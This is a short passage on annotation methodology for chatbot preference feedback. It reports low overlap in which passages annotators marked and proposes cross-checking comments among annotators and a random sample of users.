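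CH-Wang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly ever marked the same passages. The researchers kept this variation as evidence of the range of human preferences. An annotator who leaves a passage unmarked may still share someone else's objection to it. Developers could check by showing annotators each other's comments and asking whether they agree, which would take less time than writing new comments. They could do the same with a random sample of chatbot users, including those who had not commented, to see how widely the usual commenters' views are shared.
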